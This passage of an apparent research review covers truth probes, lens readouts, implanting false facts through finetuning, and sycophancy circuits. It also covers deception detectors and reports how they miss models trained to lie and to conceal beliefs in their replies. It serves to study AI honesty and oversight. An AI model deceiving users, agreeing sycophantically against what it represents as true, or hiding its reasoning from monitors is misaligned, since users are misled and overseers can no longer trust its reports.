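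This broader weakening could mean that the training made the model more credulous in general, though a separate test suggests that this effect was modest. Sutradhar and Roger measured how much more likely the model was to call a real thing real than to call an invented thing real, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.94 for the original model, 0.84 after prompt-conditioned SDF and 0.62 after ordinary SDF.

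### Push-back and citations

The prompt-conditioned model often failed to maintain the false fact when challenged, although the lens had shown almost no sign of falsity beforehand. In the push-back test, a user asked the model whether the tagged fact was accurate, objected that it contradicted reliable sources, and then told the model to correct itself. The prompt-conditioned model maintained the false fact through both objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

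The lens distinguished the original model from the trained one, but the count did not predict which facts the trained model would maintain. When Sutradhar and Roger used the count to separate facts the model sometimes maintained from those it never maintained, the AUROC was 0.47, about chance.

Ordinary SDF models did better than the prompt-conditioned model when challenged and on questions that assumed the true version of the fact. The prompt-conditioned model was weakest on egregious facts and on events after its original training ended. Ordinary SDF easily implants beliefs about such events, but Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the prompt-conditioned model has information about them only from the prompt and so attributes it to the prompt.

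A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, cited the prompt much more often. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on unseen false facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the tag. The lens results come from Qwen3-8B, so they don't show whether the falsity signal would also disappear in a model that uses a claim while attributing it to the prompt.

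### Training against the measure

To reduce these citations, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without ever naming the tag or the system prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. With this training, the model maintained the fact under push-back in 55% of conversations, up from 47%, but did slightly worse on questions that assumed the true version.

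The reward was almost the same as the belief rate, the researchers' main measure of success. They caution that training against a measure makes it harder to trust, since the model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. They used the lens partly because the reward did not depend on it.

However, the lens's output depends partly on what the model has learned to say. The lens shows which words an activation makes more likely, and both stages of training changed the model's choice of words. Before training, an editing step removed hedging and every hint of the true version from the synthetic documents. The model therefore trained on thousands of examples in which the text after a tagged fact expressed no doubt about it. Words like "false" could disappear from the lens because the model had learned not to use them in that setting, even if another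 part of the activation still marked the claim as false.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this concern, but also suggests that when training on what a model says changes the lens readout, the change can affect what the model does. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the lens even when nobody asked for a reflection. The model also became more honest about fabricated work, and its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for those words from its activations raised the score to 0.22.

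### What each readout can miss

The lens captures only a small part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part they could describe with a few lens words never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. A model can also use information outside that part. In one test, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

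*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that mostly don't need this part of the activation. A model could therefore encode a claim as false in a way that a truth probe detects but the lens does not.

A truth probe can use any feature that separates its training examples, even one the model wouldn't put into words. Slocum and colleagues' probe may just have tracked whichever answer the prompt made appropriate. It also has to label every claim, and a "true" label doesn't rule out a separate signal of doubt.

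### A hypothesis that needs a joint test

The two results would be compatible if the probe registers "true within this context" while the lens registers doubt about the context itself. This is a hypothesis, since neither study applied both readouts to the same model. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in role-play, where "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly in the lens just before Claude replied as another character and did not appear when Claude answered as itself. A truth probe might classify the character's claims as true at the same moment.

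The prompt-conditioned model shows that the lens does not always register such doubt. Sutradhar and Roger chose training settings that made the model accept a false fact when the tag contained it but not when the tag was absent. The falsity count was close to zero even though the model's acceptance depended on the context. If the hypothesis is right for ordinary models, this training must have removed either the doubt or the model's tendency to express it.

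A simpler explanation is that the two original models responded differently to their prompts. Llama 3.3 70B, given the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts, usually went along with the claim, while Qwen3-8B, given a short statement in a tag, usually did not. The readings also came from different points, one at the end of an answer to a question and the other before any question. The two readouts might have agreed on the same model at the same token.

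A joint test would do this with a shared set of claims. Each claim would need a persuasive prompt, an explicit instruction to pretend and a neutral passage of the same length. Researchers would calibrate both readouts on ordinary true and false statements, then take readings at the end of the prompt and again after a question. They would record the model's answers and separately analyse the cases where it goes along with the false claim, because in the other cases the lens may only detect that the model is about to object. The table gives the possible results for the cases where the model goes along.

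| Truth probe | Falsity count | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| True | High | The probe follows the context while the model still has some doubt, as the hypothesis predicts |
| True | Low | The prompt has changed both readouts, or the lens has missed the doubt |
| False | High | Both readouts follow stored knowledge, and the original disagreement came from the models or prompts |
| False | Low | The model encodes the claim as false but is not inclined to say so |

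If the probe also classified a claim as true in the pretend condition, where the prompt openly calls the claim a pretence, a "true" reading under a persuasive prompt would be poor evidence that the model had accepted the claim.

Extending this test to claims with falsity labels would need another control. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can bring it into the lens almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it. The word "incorrect" in the Paris sentence could therefore raise the falsity count regardless of what the model represents about France. Researchers would have to compare that sentence with a prompt of the same length in which "incorrect" applies to a different claim.

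## Causal tests: how a claim in the context overrides stored knowledge

A probe can detect a signal that the model never uses, because later layers may compute the answer from other parts of the activation. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, is one example. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes earlier work in which Genadi and colleagues used probes to detect sycophancy in a model's activations, but steering the model along the probe's direction had only a limited effect.

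To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers change it while the model runs. Steering adds a vector to the activations. Patching replaces some activations with those from a run on another prompt. Ablation removes something, such as the output of one attention head or the part of an activation that lies along a given direction. For a direction d of length 1, this last operation turns an activation h into

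h′ = h − (h · d) d

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along d = (1, 0) gives (0, 4). If the model's output changes after an intervention like this, the altered part can affect the output. This is weaker evidence that it normally does, because a large change can produce activations that the model would never compute on its own.

### Steering along a truth direction

Schouten and colleagues tested whether the truth direction carries a premise's influence on a related hypothesis. They took premises marked "correct" and pushed the activations at the label word and the full stop after it towards the false end of the direction, in layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b. The size of the push was the distance between the average true and average false activations.

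Supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as expected if the model now treated the premise as false. The largest change was about ten percentage points. In the same model, changing the label in the text from "correct" to "incorrect" had lowered the probability of supported hypotheses by 9 to 28 points, depending on the probe. The truth direction therefore probably carries only part of the label's effect.

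The push might also have simply damaged the model's representation of the premise. The probe's readings would then move back towards 0.5, which would also lower them for supported hypotheses and raise them for contradicted ones. But a push of the same length had less effect along the logistic-regression direction than along the mass-mean direction, so the direction mattered as well as the size. The experiment measured only the probe's reading of the hypothesis, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers would have changed.

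Adarsh and colleagues steered along a mass-mean direction and measured whether a model's answer to their support-or-refute prompts switched. When the prompt included a passage, every answer switched in the Llama, Mistral and SmolLM models. In Qwen3-4B, all answers switched after passages that agreed with stored knowledge, but only 11% did after passages that contradicted it. Without the passages, the rates for these two datasets already differed, at 100% and 57%, so the contradiction explains at most part of the gap.

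These figures come from the layer and steering strength that switched the most answers in each case. They show that some push along the direction can switch answers, but not that the differences that normally occur along it determine the answer. The push may also have changed only the answer the model was about to give, which these prompts specified.

The effect of steering can also depend on the preceding conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction at the token just before Gemma's answer to predict whether "Yes" was the factual answer. Without a preceding conversation, steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly its usual effect.

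Both conversations reversed the truth readout, but only one reversed the effect of steering. The two measurements come from different tokens, one at the answer and one before it, which may explain the discrepancy. For that reason, Lampinen and colleagues also don't treat the steering experiment as a test of whether the model uses the direction their main probe found.

### Heads that recall and heads that copy

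Other researchers have looked for the parts of a network that supply each competing answer. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They told each model something false, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked it for the capital of France. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement.

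They blocked attention between pairs of tokens to see how information reached the last token, where the model answers. In GPT-2 XL, information about the question arrived first. In later layers, the last token then drew on two words in the false statement, retrieving the stored answer, Paris, from "France" and copying the context's answer from "Rome". When the model answered "Paris", blocking access to "Rome" made that answer more probable, and blocking access to "France" made it less probable.

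Jin and colleagues found that mostly different attention heads retrieve stored answers and copy answers from the text, and they call these memory heads and context heads. To measure a head's importance, they replaced its output with the output from a run in which the false answer was missing, and recorded how the model's preference between that answer and the stored one changed. Across eight models, removing heads that favoured the context raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing heads that favoured stored knowledge raised the share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

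The stored fact was therefore still available in most cases where the model repeated the context's answer. But this doesn't show that the model represented the statement about Rome as false. One set of heads can promote "Paris" and another "Rome", and the stronger set can determine the output without any part of the network representing whether the statement is true. A correct answer may also come from the context rather than from stored knowledge. When the prompt contained one correct and one false statement, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer 97.6% of the time, and it appeared to copy that answer from the text.

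Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that whether an attention head acts as a memory head or a context head depends on the prompt. Working mainly in Gemma-2b, they compared a single sentence asserting a false answer with a coherent, persuasive passage supporting the same answer. For the single sentence, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer, by 0.11 to 0.18. With the persuasive passage, removing two of these heads lowered that probability, by 0.13 and 0.17, which means that the two heads were now supporting the false answer.

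The effects of removing heads also weren't additive. With the persuasive passage, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03 before any heads were removed. Removing the most useful head raised this to 0.12, removing the top three raised it to 0.24, and removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing early heads alters the input to later ones, which then behave differently. Their method runs the model twice, saves the outputs of selected heads in the first run, and adds scaled copies of them in the second. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

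*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) searches for a whole set of attention heads, because testing heads one at a time ignores how they interact. The set it finds processes the context even when the context doesn't conflict with stored knowledge. So when a false claim appears to override a stored fact, part of the effect may be a general tendency to reuse text from the prompt.

Whether a model follows the context also depends on how firmly it learned the fact. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Llama model that could answer from either the context or its training followed the context in 84.6% of cases when its knowledge was least certain and 53.8% when it was most certain. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that false claims are harder to implant when they contradict basic knowledge.

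A conflict between the context and stored knowledge may leave a signal in the residual stream, and Adarsh and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues that probes for one. Such a signal could be used to detect the conflict, but it could look the same whether a false passage contradicts a correct memory or a true passage corrects an outdated one.

### A user's wrong opinion

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a user's unsupported claim, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before multiple-choice exam questions. The claimed answer was always wrong. The seven models tested, each with about 7 billion parameters, chose it 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). These figures include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the claim changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

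A user's claim to be a beginner or an expert changed a model's agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. Stating an opinion in the first person ("I believe") rather than the third ("they believe") had a larger effect, increasing agreement by 13.6% on average.

To locate the shift towards the user's answer, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer, they obtained a score l for each of the four options and converted it to a decision score:

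DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

The highest-ranked option gets a score of 1 and the lowest-ranked gets 0. In Llama's first ten layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear advantage. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion. If the prompt contained the user's opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead instead, and the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer.

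The decision score doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers an option. If the four options score 2, 5, 3 and 1, their decision scores are 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0. Scores of 2.01, 2.04, 2.02 and 2.00 give the same decision scores, although the model is almost indifferent between those options. We can infer from a low average for the correct answer that it often scored below another option, but not how far below.

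Wang and colleagues also patched activations between runs with and without the opinion. Inserting activations from the run without it into the run with it reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32, Llama's last, where the difference between the runs was largest. An activation there is one step from the output, so replacing it largely replaces the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the shift at layers 16 to 19 causes the agreement, which patching at those layers would do.

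### Whether "overridden" is the right word

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the opinion prevents a preference for the correct answer from forming, so "pre-empted" would describe the average case better than "overridden". "Overridden" implies that the model first settled on the correct answer and then replaced it, and their curves don't show this sequence. The curves are averages, though, so they could hide some questions on which the model did switch away from the correct answer.

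The logit lens could also miss a fact that the model has retrieved. For instance, Llama might represent that Canberra is the capital of Australia before connecting that fact to option C. The evidence suggests that Llama doesn't favor the correct answer early on, but it doesn't show whether Llama retrieved the fact.

An override in the stricter sense does seem to occur when the prompt contains examples with wrong labels. In experiments by Halawi and colleagues, cited by Pandey (2026) in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, the middle layers computed the correct label for a new example, and later heads then copied the wrong one.

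### A circuit shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey argues that sycophantic models also register the user's error before they agree. The study covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and compares two tasks that use different trivia questions. In one, a user states a belief and asks, "Am I correct?" Pandey calls the other "factual lying", although the model only judges whether a statement is true or false.

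For each task, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their average output differed between right and wrong claims. In a model with N heads, the two tasks' top √N heads would have about one head in common by chance. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of its top 15 were the same for both tasks. Across the twelve models, the two tasks shared 40% to 87% of their top heads. When Pandey told seven of the models to lie, the overlap with the sycophancy heads was 25% to 74%.

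Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, so the heads help this model resist agreeing with them. Its accuracy on true/false questions barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. If the heads were the model's only means of detecting false claims, accuracy should have fallen. Either other parts of the network can also detect false claims, or the heads mainly help an existing judgement influence the reply. Pandey concludes that the circuit controls deference and not knowledge.

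The effect varies considerably between models.

| Model | Intervention | Agreement before | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Set shared heads to zero | 28% | +53 |
| Qwen3-8B | Set shared heads to zero | 100% | −61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Replace shared heads' output with its average | 39% | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Replace shared heads' output with its average | 3.5% | +3 |
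| Gemma-2-27B | Remove the sycophancy direction | 10.5% | +89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Remove the sycophancy direction | 39% | +10.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Remove the sycophancy direction | 3.5% | +27 |

The shared heads reduced agreement in Gemma-2-2B but increased it in Qwen3-8B, so a head's high rank doesn't determine whether it increases or reduces agreement. In the 70-billion-parameter models, changing the heads had little effect, which Pandey attributes to other pathways that carry the same information. Removing the whole direction still increased agreement.

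The two Llama models share their original training and differ only in later training, which cut agreement from 39% to 3.5%. The number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Training can evidently make a model much less sycophantic while leaving most of this structure in place.

### Evidence that the model registers the error

Overlapping heads don't establish that a model represents the user's opinion as wrong when it agrees. Pandey's probes provide stronger evidence. They were trained to tell wrong user opinions from right ones, and they also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. But Gemma-2-2B rejected most wrong opinions, so a probe could learn to detect that the model was about to disagree, and on the other task that it was about to answer "false".

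Qwen3-8B is a better test because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set. A difference in its activations between right and wrong opinions therefore can't simply reflect whether it was about to say yes or no, although it may have been less likely to say yes to the wrong ones. Its probe scored 0.85, which is the study's best evidence that a model can register an error and agree anyway. Silencing its heads didn't change its score on the true/false questions, but this is uninformative because the score was only 50%, which is what guessing would give on a balanced set.

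Ying and colleagues had reported weaker transfer in the other direction, with truth probes scoring only 0.59 to 0.62 on sycophancy in chat models. Pandey's explanation is that ordinary probes pick up features specific to one task, while a simple difference of averages isolates the features the tasks share. But the appendix describes the probes that scored 0.83 to 0.85 as ordinary logistic regression on the residual stream, so the explanation doesn't resolve the disagreement.

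If a user's claim overrides stored knowledge, a model that gives in should lean towards the correct answer in earlier layers and away from it in later ones. Pandey also looked for this sequence, using the logit lens to compare, at each layer, trials in which the model resisted the user with trials in which it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at layer 19 of 26, at more than twice its final size, and Mistral-7B had a similar peak. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the final layer. A peak in the middle fits an override but doesn't establish one, because a change in either group could produce it.

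### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Models also defer to users on matters of opinion, where there is no fact to override. Baez and colleagues compared these cases with factual ones in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each conversation, the assistant corrects a false claim or declines to take a side on an opinion, and then the user pushes back. They sorted the model's replies by whether it gave in, kept 500 replies where it did and 500 where it didn't for facts, and the same numbers for opinions, and read the activations at the end of the conversation.

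| Model | Trained on facts, tested on facts | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The scores are AUROCs. Steering gave similar results. In Gemma, the factual and opinion vectors had a cosine of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of conversation as on its own. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11, and the opinion vector changed the sycophancy rate on opinions by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by 19. Applying the two vectors separately reduced sycophancy to 7% for opinions and 9% for facts, compared with 14% and 11% for a single combined vector.

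Pandey found almost no alignment between factual and opinion directions in any model tested, which seems to conflict with the Gemma result. However, the two studies used different models and measured different directions. Pandey's factual direction separates wrong users from right ones before the model replies, whereas Baez and colleagues' direction separates replies that give in from replies that don't. A model could represent a user's factual error differently from a disputed opinion, yet represent giving in to either one the same way. In Gemma-3-12B, a vector built only from opinions changed how often the model gave in on facts, so steering a model away from sycophancy may work without changing how it represents the fact.

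## What this means for lie detection and for eliciting latent knowledge

A model may be lying if it agrees with a mistaken user while its activations represent the user's claim as false. Lying requires saying something other than what one believes, so a false answer alone doesn't show that a model is lying. The model may never have learned the fact, it may be unsure, or the context may have changed what it represents as true.

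Early truth probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers took the difference as a sign that models lie. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For each question, they compared the confidence of the model's output with that of a linear probe. They used the word "deception" only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong.

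Such cases were prominent in only one of three datasets, CREAK, a collection of true and false claims. On CREAK, the GPT-J probe was right 71.0% of the time and the output 50.4%. But the probe also made many errors, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt might change the pattern. On the other datasets, most disagreements arose where the probe or the output was uncertain. A weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, so each had some information the other lacked. A disagreement between a probe and an output is therefore weak evidence of a lie unless the model has learned the fact well.

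### Missed lies and false alarms

Suppose a truth probe serves as a lie detector, so that it flags a reply whenever it classifies the claim in it as false. The numbers in this example are invented. A model tells 100 lies. In 50 of them, the encoding of the claim stays as it was without the context, and the detector catches 90%. In the other 50, the encoding has moved with the context, so the falsehood usually reads as true, and the detector catches 10%. The total is

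0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 45 + 5 = 50

so the detector catches half of the lies. A benchmark that contained only lies with a stable encoding would give the same detector a score of 90%.

The 50 cases with a moved encoding may not be lies, depending on what counts as the model's belief. If the encoding shows what the model believes in that context, the model is sincerely asserting something false in those cases. Only the other 50 are then lies, and the detector catches 45 of them and raises five false alarms. If the model's usual belief is what counts, all 100 cases are lies and the detector misses half. The model may also still represent the fact correctly in the moved cases, with the probe picking up something else, such as which answer fits the context. Those cases would then be lies under either definition, and a better probe could catch them.

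Papers on lie detection differ on which of the model's beliefs a lie must contradict. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false in the context where it makes the statement, and doesn't require an intention to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's "default belief", the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues chose this for safety reasons, since a user reads the same false content whatever caused it.

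*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) mentions a case that is a problem for the first definition. A model could deceive a user without any persona lying, by switching to a persona that doesn't know the answer. Even a perfect detector would miss this if it looked only for a conflict with the current persona's beliefs.

False alarms can occur when a model produces a falsehood openly. If a user asks for a translation of a false sentence, a truth probe may correctly classify the sentence as false, but the model hasn't lied by translating it. *Position* (2026) tested deception probes on honest replies of this kind, including sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, translations, and lines recited by an actor. The probes often had high false-alarm rates. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a standard deception probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

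Even a modest amount of fiction or quotation can make most of a detector's flags false alarms. Suppose we also run the hypothetical detector on 1,000 honest replies, 100 of which are fiction or quotation. If it flags half of those 100 and 1% of the other 900, it raises 59 false alarms, more than the 50 lies it catches.

The definition of a lie also determines what counts as a false alarm. *Position* counts as honest the replies of a "medieval peasant" who says false things because of what the character knows. Von Klinski and colleagues include a medieval physician among their personas and label its false medical claims as lies. A probe that flagged both characters would raise a false alarm in the first study and make a correct detection in the second.

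### Probes for deceptive intent

A truth probe is trained on statements labelled true or false, while a deception probe is trained on examples labelled honest or deceptive, labels that need not match whether the model's statements are true. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a deception probe on scientific facts. They presented each fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Because both groups contained the same statements, the probe could not separate them by whether a statement was true.

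Such a probe might detect an intention to deceive, or only the instruction. Jayabahu ran a control in which the replies stated no value at all, so they did not differ in whether they were lies. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. A high score at separating honest from dishonest instructions therefore doesn't establish that a probe detects lies.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged their probe's scores over each reply and set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play replies, down from 96%. This implies that the original threshold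 was too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

An example in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* shows how detecting deceptive intent can differ from detecting false statements. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before two crashes. The standard probe flags a truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts for overt lies classifies it as honest. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when a model's role would call for a lie, and that the other probe responds more to whether the reply is correct.

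A model can also deceive without stating anything false, by leaving out what matters. *AgentDecept* (2026) therefore has separate categories for falsification, concealment and equivocation by AI agents. A truth probe cannot detect concealment that consists only of true statements.

The results also show that a high AUROC can be misleading for a detector that must rarely raise false alarms. The falsification probe had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Because the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it reread the work of Google's Gemini, the probe gives no direct evidence about what Gemini represented as true, though it may be useful for auditing.

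### Liars' Bench and the problem of trained liars

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, varies what models lie about and why, and includes models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes like Goldowsky-Dill's had a balanced accuracy near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly classified as honest, so chance is 0.5.

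The best detector overall was a language model that read the transcript, but it missed lies that depend on what the speaking model knows. If a model falsely denies knowing an answer, a reader who sees only the denial cannot check it. *The Geometry of Lies* tries to detect such lies with a "knowledge direction". The researchers write a denial for the model and compare its activations on questions it can answer with those on questions nobody can answer. Unlike a truth probe, which concerns whether a particular claim is true, this method concerns whether the model has an answer.

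Some of the poor results on *Liars' Bench* may come from errors in its labels. One setting pressures models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct in this setting. It disagreed with 34% of them in samples labelled as lies and 13% in samples labelled honest. If the marked answer is wrong, a response labelled as a lie for contradicting it may be truthful.

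Training a model to lie creates a different problem, because it may learn to produce a false denial without holding the belief it denies. One earlier model was trained to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered, it assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. When one of these models translates a user's sentence into French, it uses feminine word endings, but when asked, it says it has no information about the user's gender.

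The table compares detectors on prompted lies with detectors on these trained liars. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

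Goldowsky-Dill's probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was almost at chance. Much of the drop must therefore come from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary replies. Training was not the only cause, because this probe was also at chance when they prompted an untrained model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so only its result suggests that training itself made the lies harder to detect.

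A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help in a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Lies told in character

Sturgeon and colleagues found that personas had only a small effect on a truth probe, but they placed the test statements in the user's turn. Von Klinski and colleagues tested falsehoods that models produced themselves. They gave three models 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a phrenologist and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, and collected 8,916 replies. For each question, the ordinary assistant gave a correct answer and the persona gave a false one.

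In the first test, each reply followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the persona's prompt without detecting truth. In the second test, both replies followed the persona's prompt, which removed this shortcut. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the persona's prompt | Compliance test |
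|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truth probe in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The compliance test helps explain the failures. For example, a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. Every older probe in the table ranked the false answers above the true ones more often than not. These probes had evidently learned something close to "the reply does what it should". Lampinen and colleagues suspected the same confusion in their first probe.

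The new probe is a truth probe whose training data also includes examples where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. These examples make up a third of the data, and their labels follow the facts. The new probe was the only one that scored at least 0.900 in all three models, whichever prompt preceded the replies.

This result is relevant to the 50 lies in the invented example where the encoding appeared to move. Under a persona's prompt, the difference between true and false seemed to disappear or reverse when measured with Goldowsky-Dill's probe. The new probe recovered the difference from the same model and replies, so the problem was with the older probe. At least for these personas, the model kept a usable representation of its ordinary answers.

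The remedy resembles the opposite-day data that Lampinen and colleagues used, but their probe still reversed after a conversation about chakras. Both studies included the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so a difference between models can't explain the different results. The cause is more likely a difference in the kind of claim, the token the probe reads, or the source of the role, as in the comparison with Sturgeon and colleagues. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single replies and leave longer conversations to future work.

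Their probe may also have weaknesses that nobody has found yet. In Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for confusing truth with something else, but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the persona's prompt. Some other confusion must have caused that failure. A high AUROC within each persona doesn't guarantee that one threshold would work for all personas.

### Why test cases are hard to label

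To test any of these detectors, researchers need replies they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are missing for strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether a reply is deceptive in this sense depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and a transcript may fit several combinations of the two.

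Role-play is one source of ambiguity. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, a system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the reply as a scene and described the agent's posture and gaze. It may have been writing fiction and assumed that the user would recognise it as fiction. In such scenarios, Gemini almost always stopped role-playing when told that it could.

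A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, asking it to stop role-playing usually failed, and only strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak made it give its real identity. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini readily dropped the role in response to the same request. Smith and colleagues infer that the first prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is a sincere error, but a test based on Gemini's usual answer would label it a lie.

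This inference is reasonable but not certain, since Gemini might treat the plain prompt as a firmer instruction. Asking more questions may not resolve the uncertainty, because people normally test for a belief by checking whether the answers stay consistent, and a model maintaining a lie would also give consistent answers.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) is carefully designed but still faces this problem. The researchers ask a model an exam question ten times in a neutral setting and keep the question only if all ten answers agree. They then add a hint that points to a different answer and sample up to 16 replies, looking for some that follow the hint and some that don't. Both kinds of reply come from the same prompt, so a probe can't separate them by detecting the hint. But labeling the replies that follow the hint as deceptive assumes that the model still believes its first answer. The hint might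 instead have served as evidence and changed what the model believes.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labelling problem. Targeting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes in that context. Labels taken from written reasoning are clear when the model states a plan to deceive. But they mark every unstated deception as honest, and reading the activations would be most useful in those cases.

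One of their proposals tests a lie detector without labelling individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards successful lying, and one of them gets the detector. If that model wins well over half the games, the detector has provided useful information. The researchers would need to vary the games, because a detector could do well in Werewolf, for example, by identifying the werewolves without detecting any lies.

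They also propose comparing a belief that is stable across contexts with one that changes easily, and studying agents whose actions might contradict their words. The comparison would be most relevant to the invented example, because it would help establish which falsehoods belong in each group of 50.

### The hope for one fixed truth readout

A simple approach to ELK is to train a readout on claims people can check and then apply it, unchanged, to claims they can't. For a linear probe, the score of a claim s in a context c is

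score(s, c) = w · h(s, c) + b

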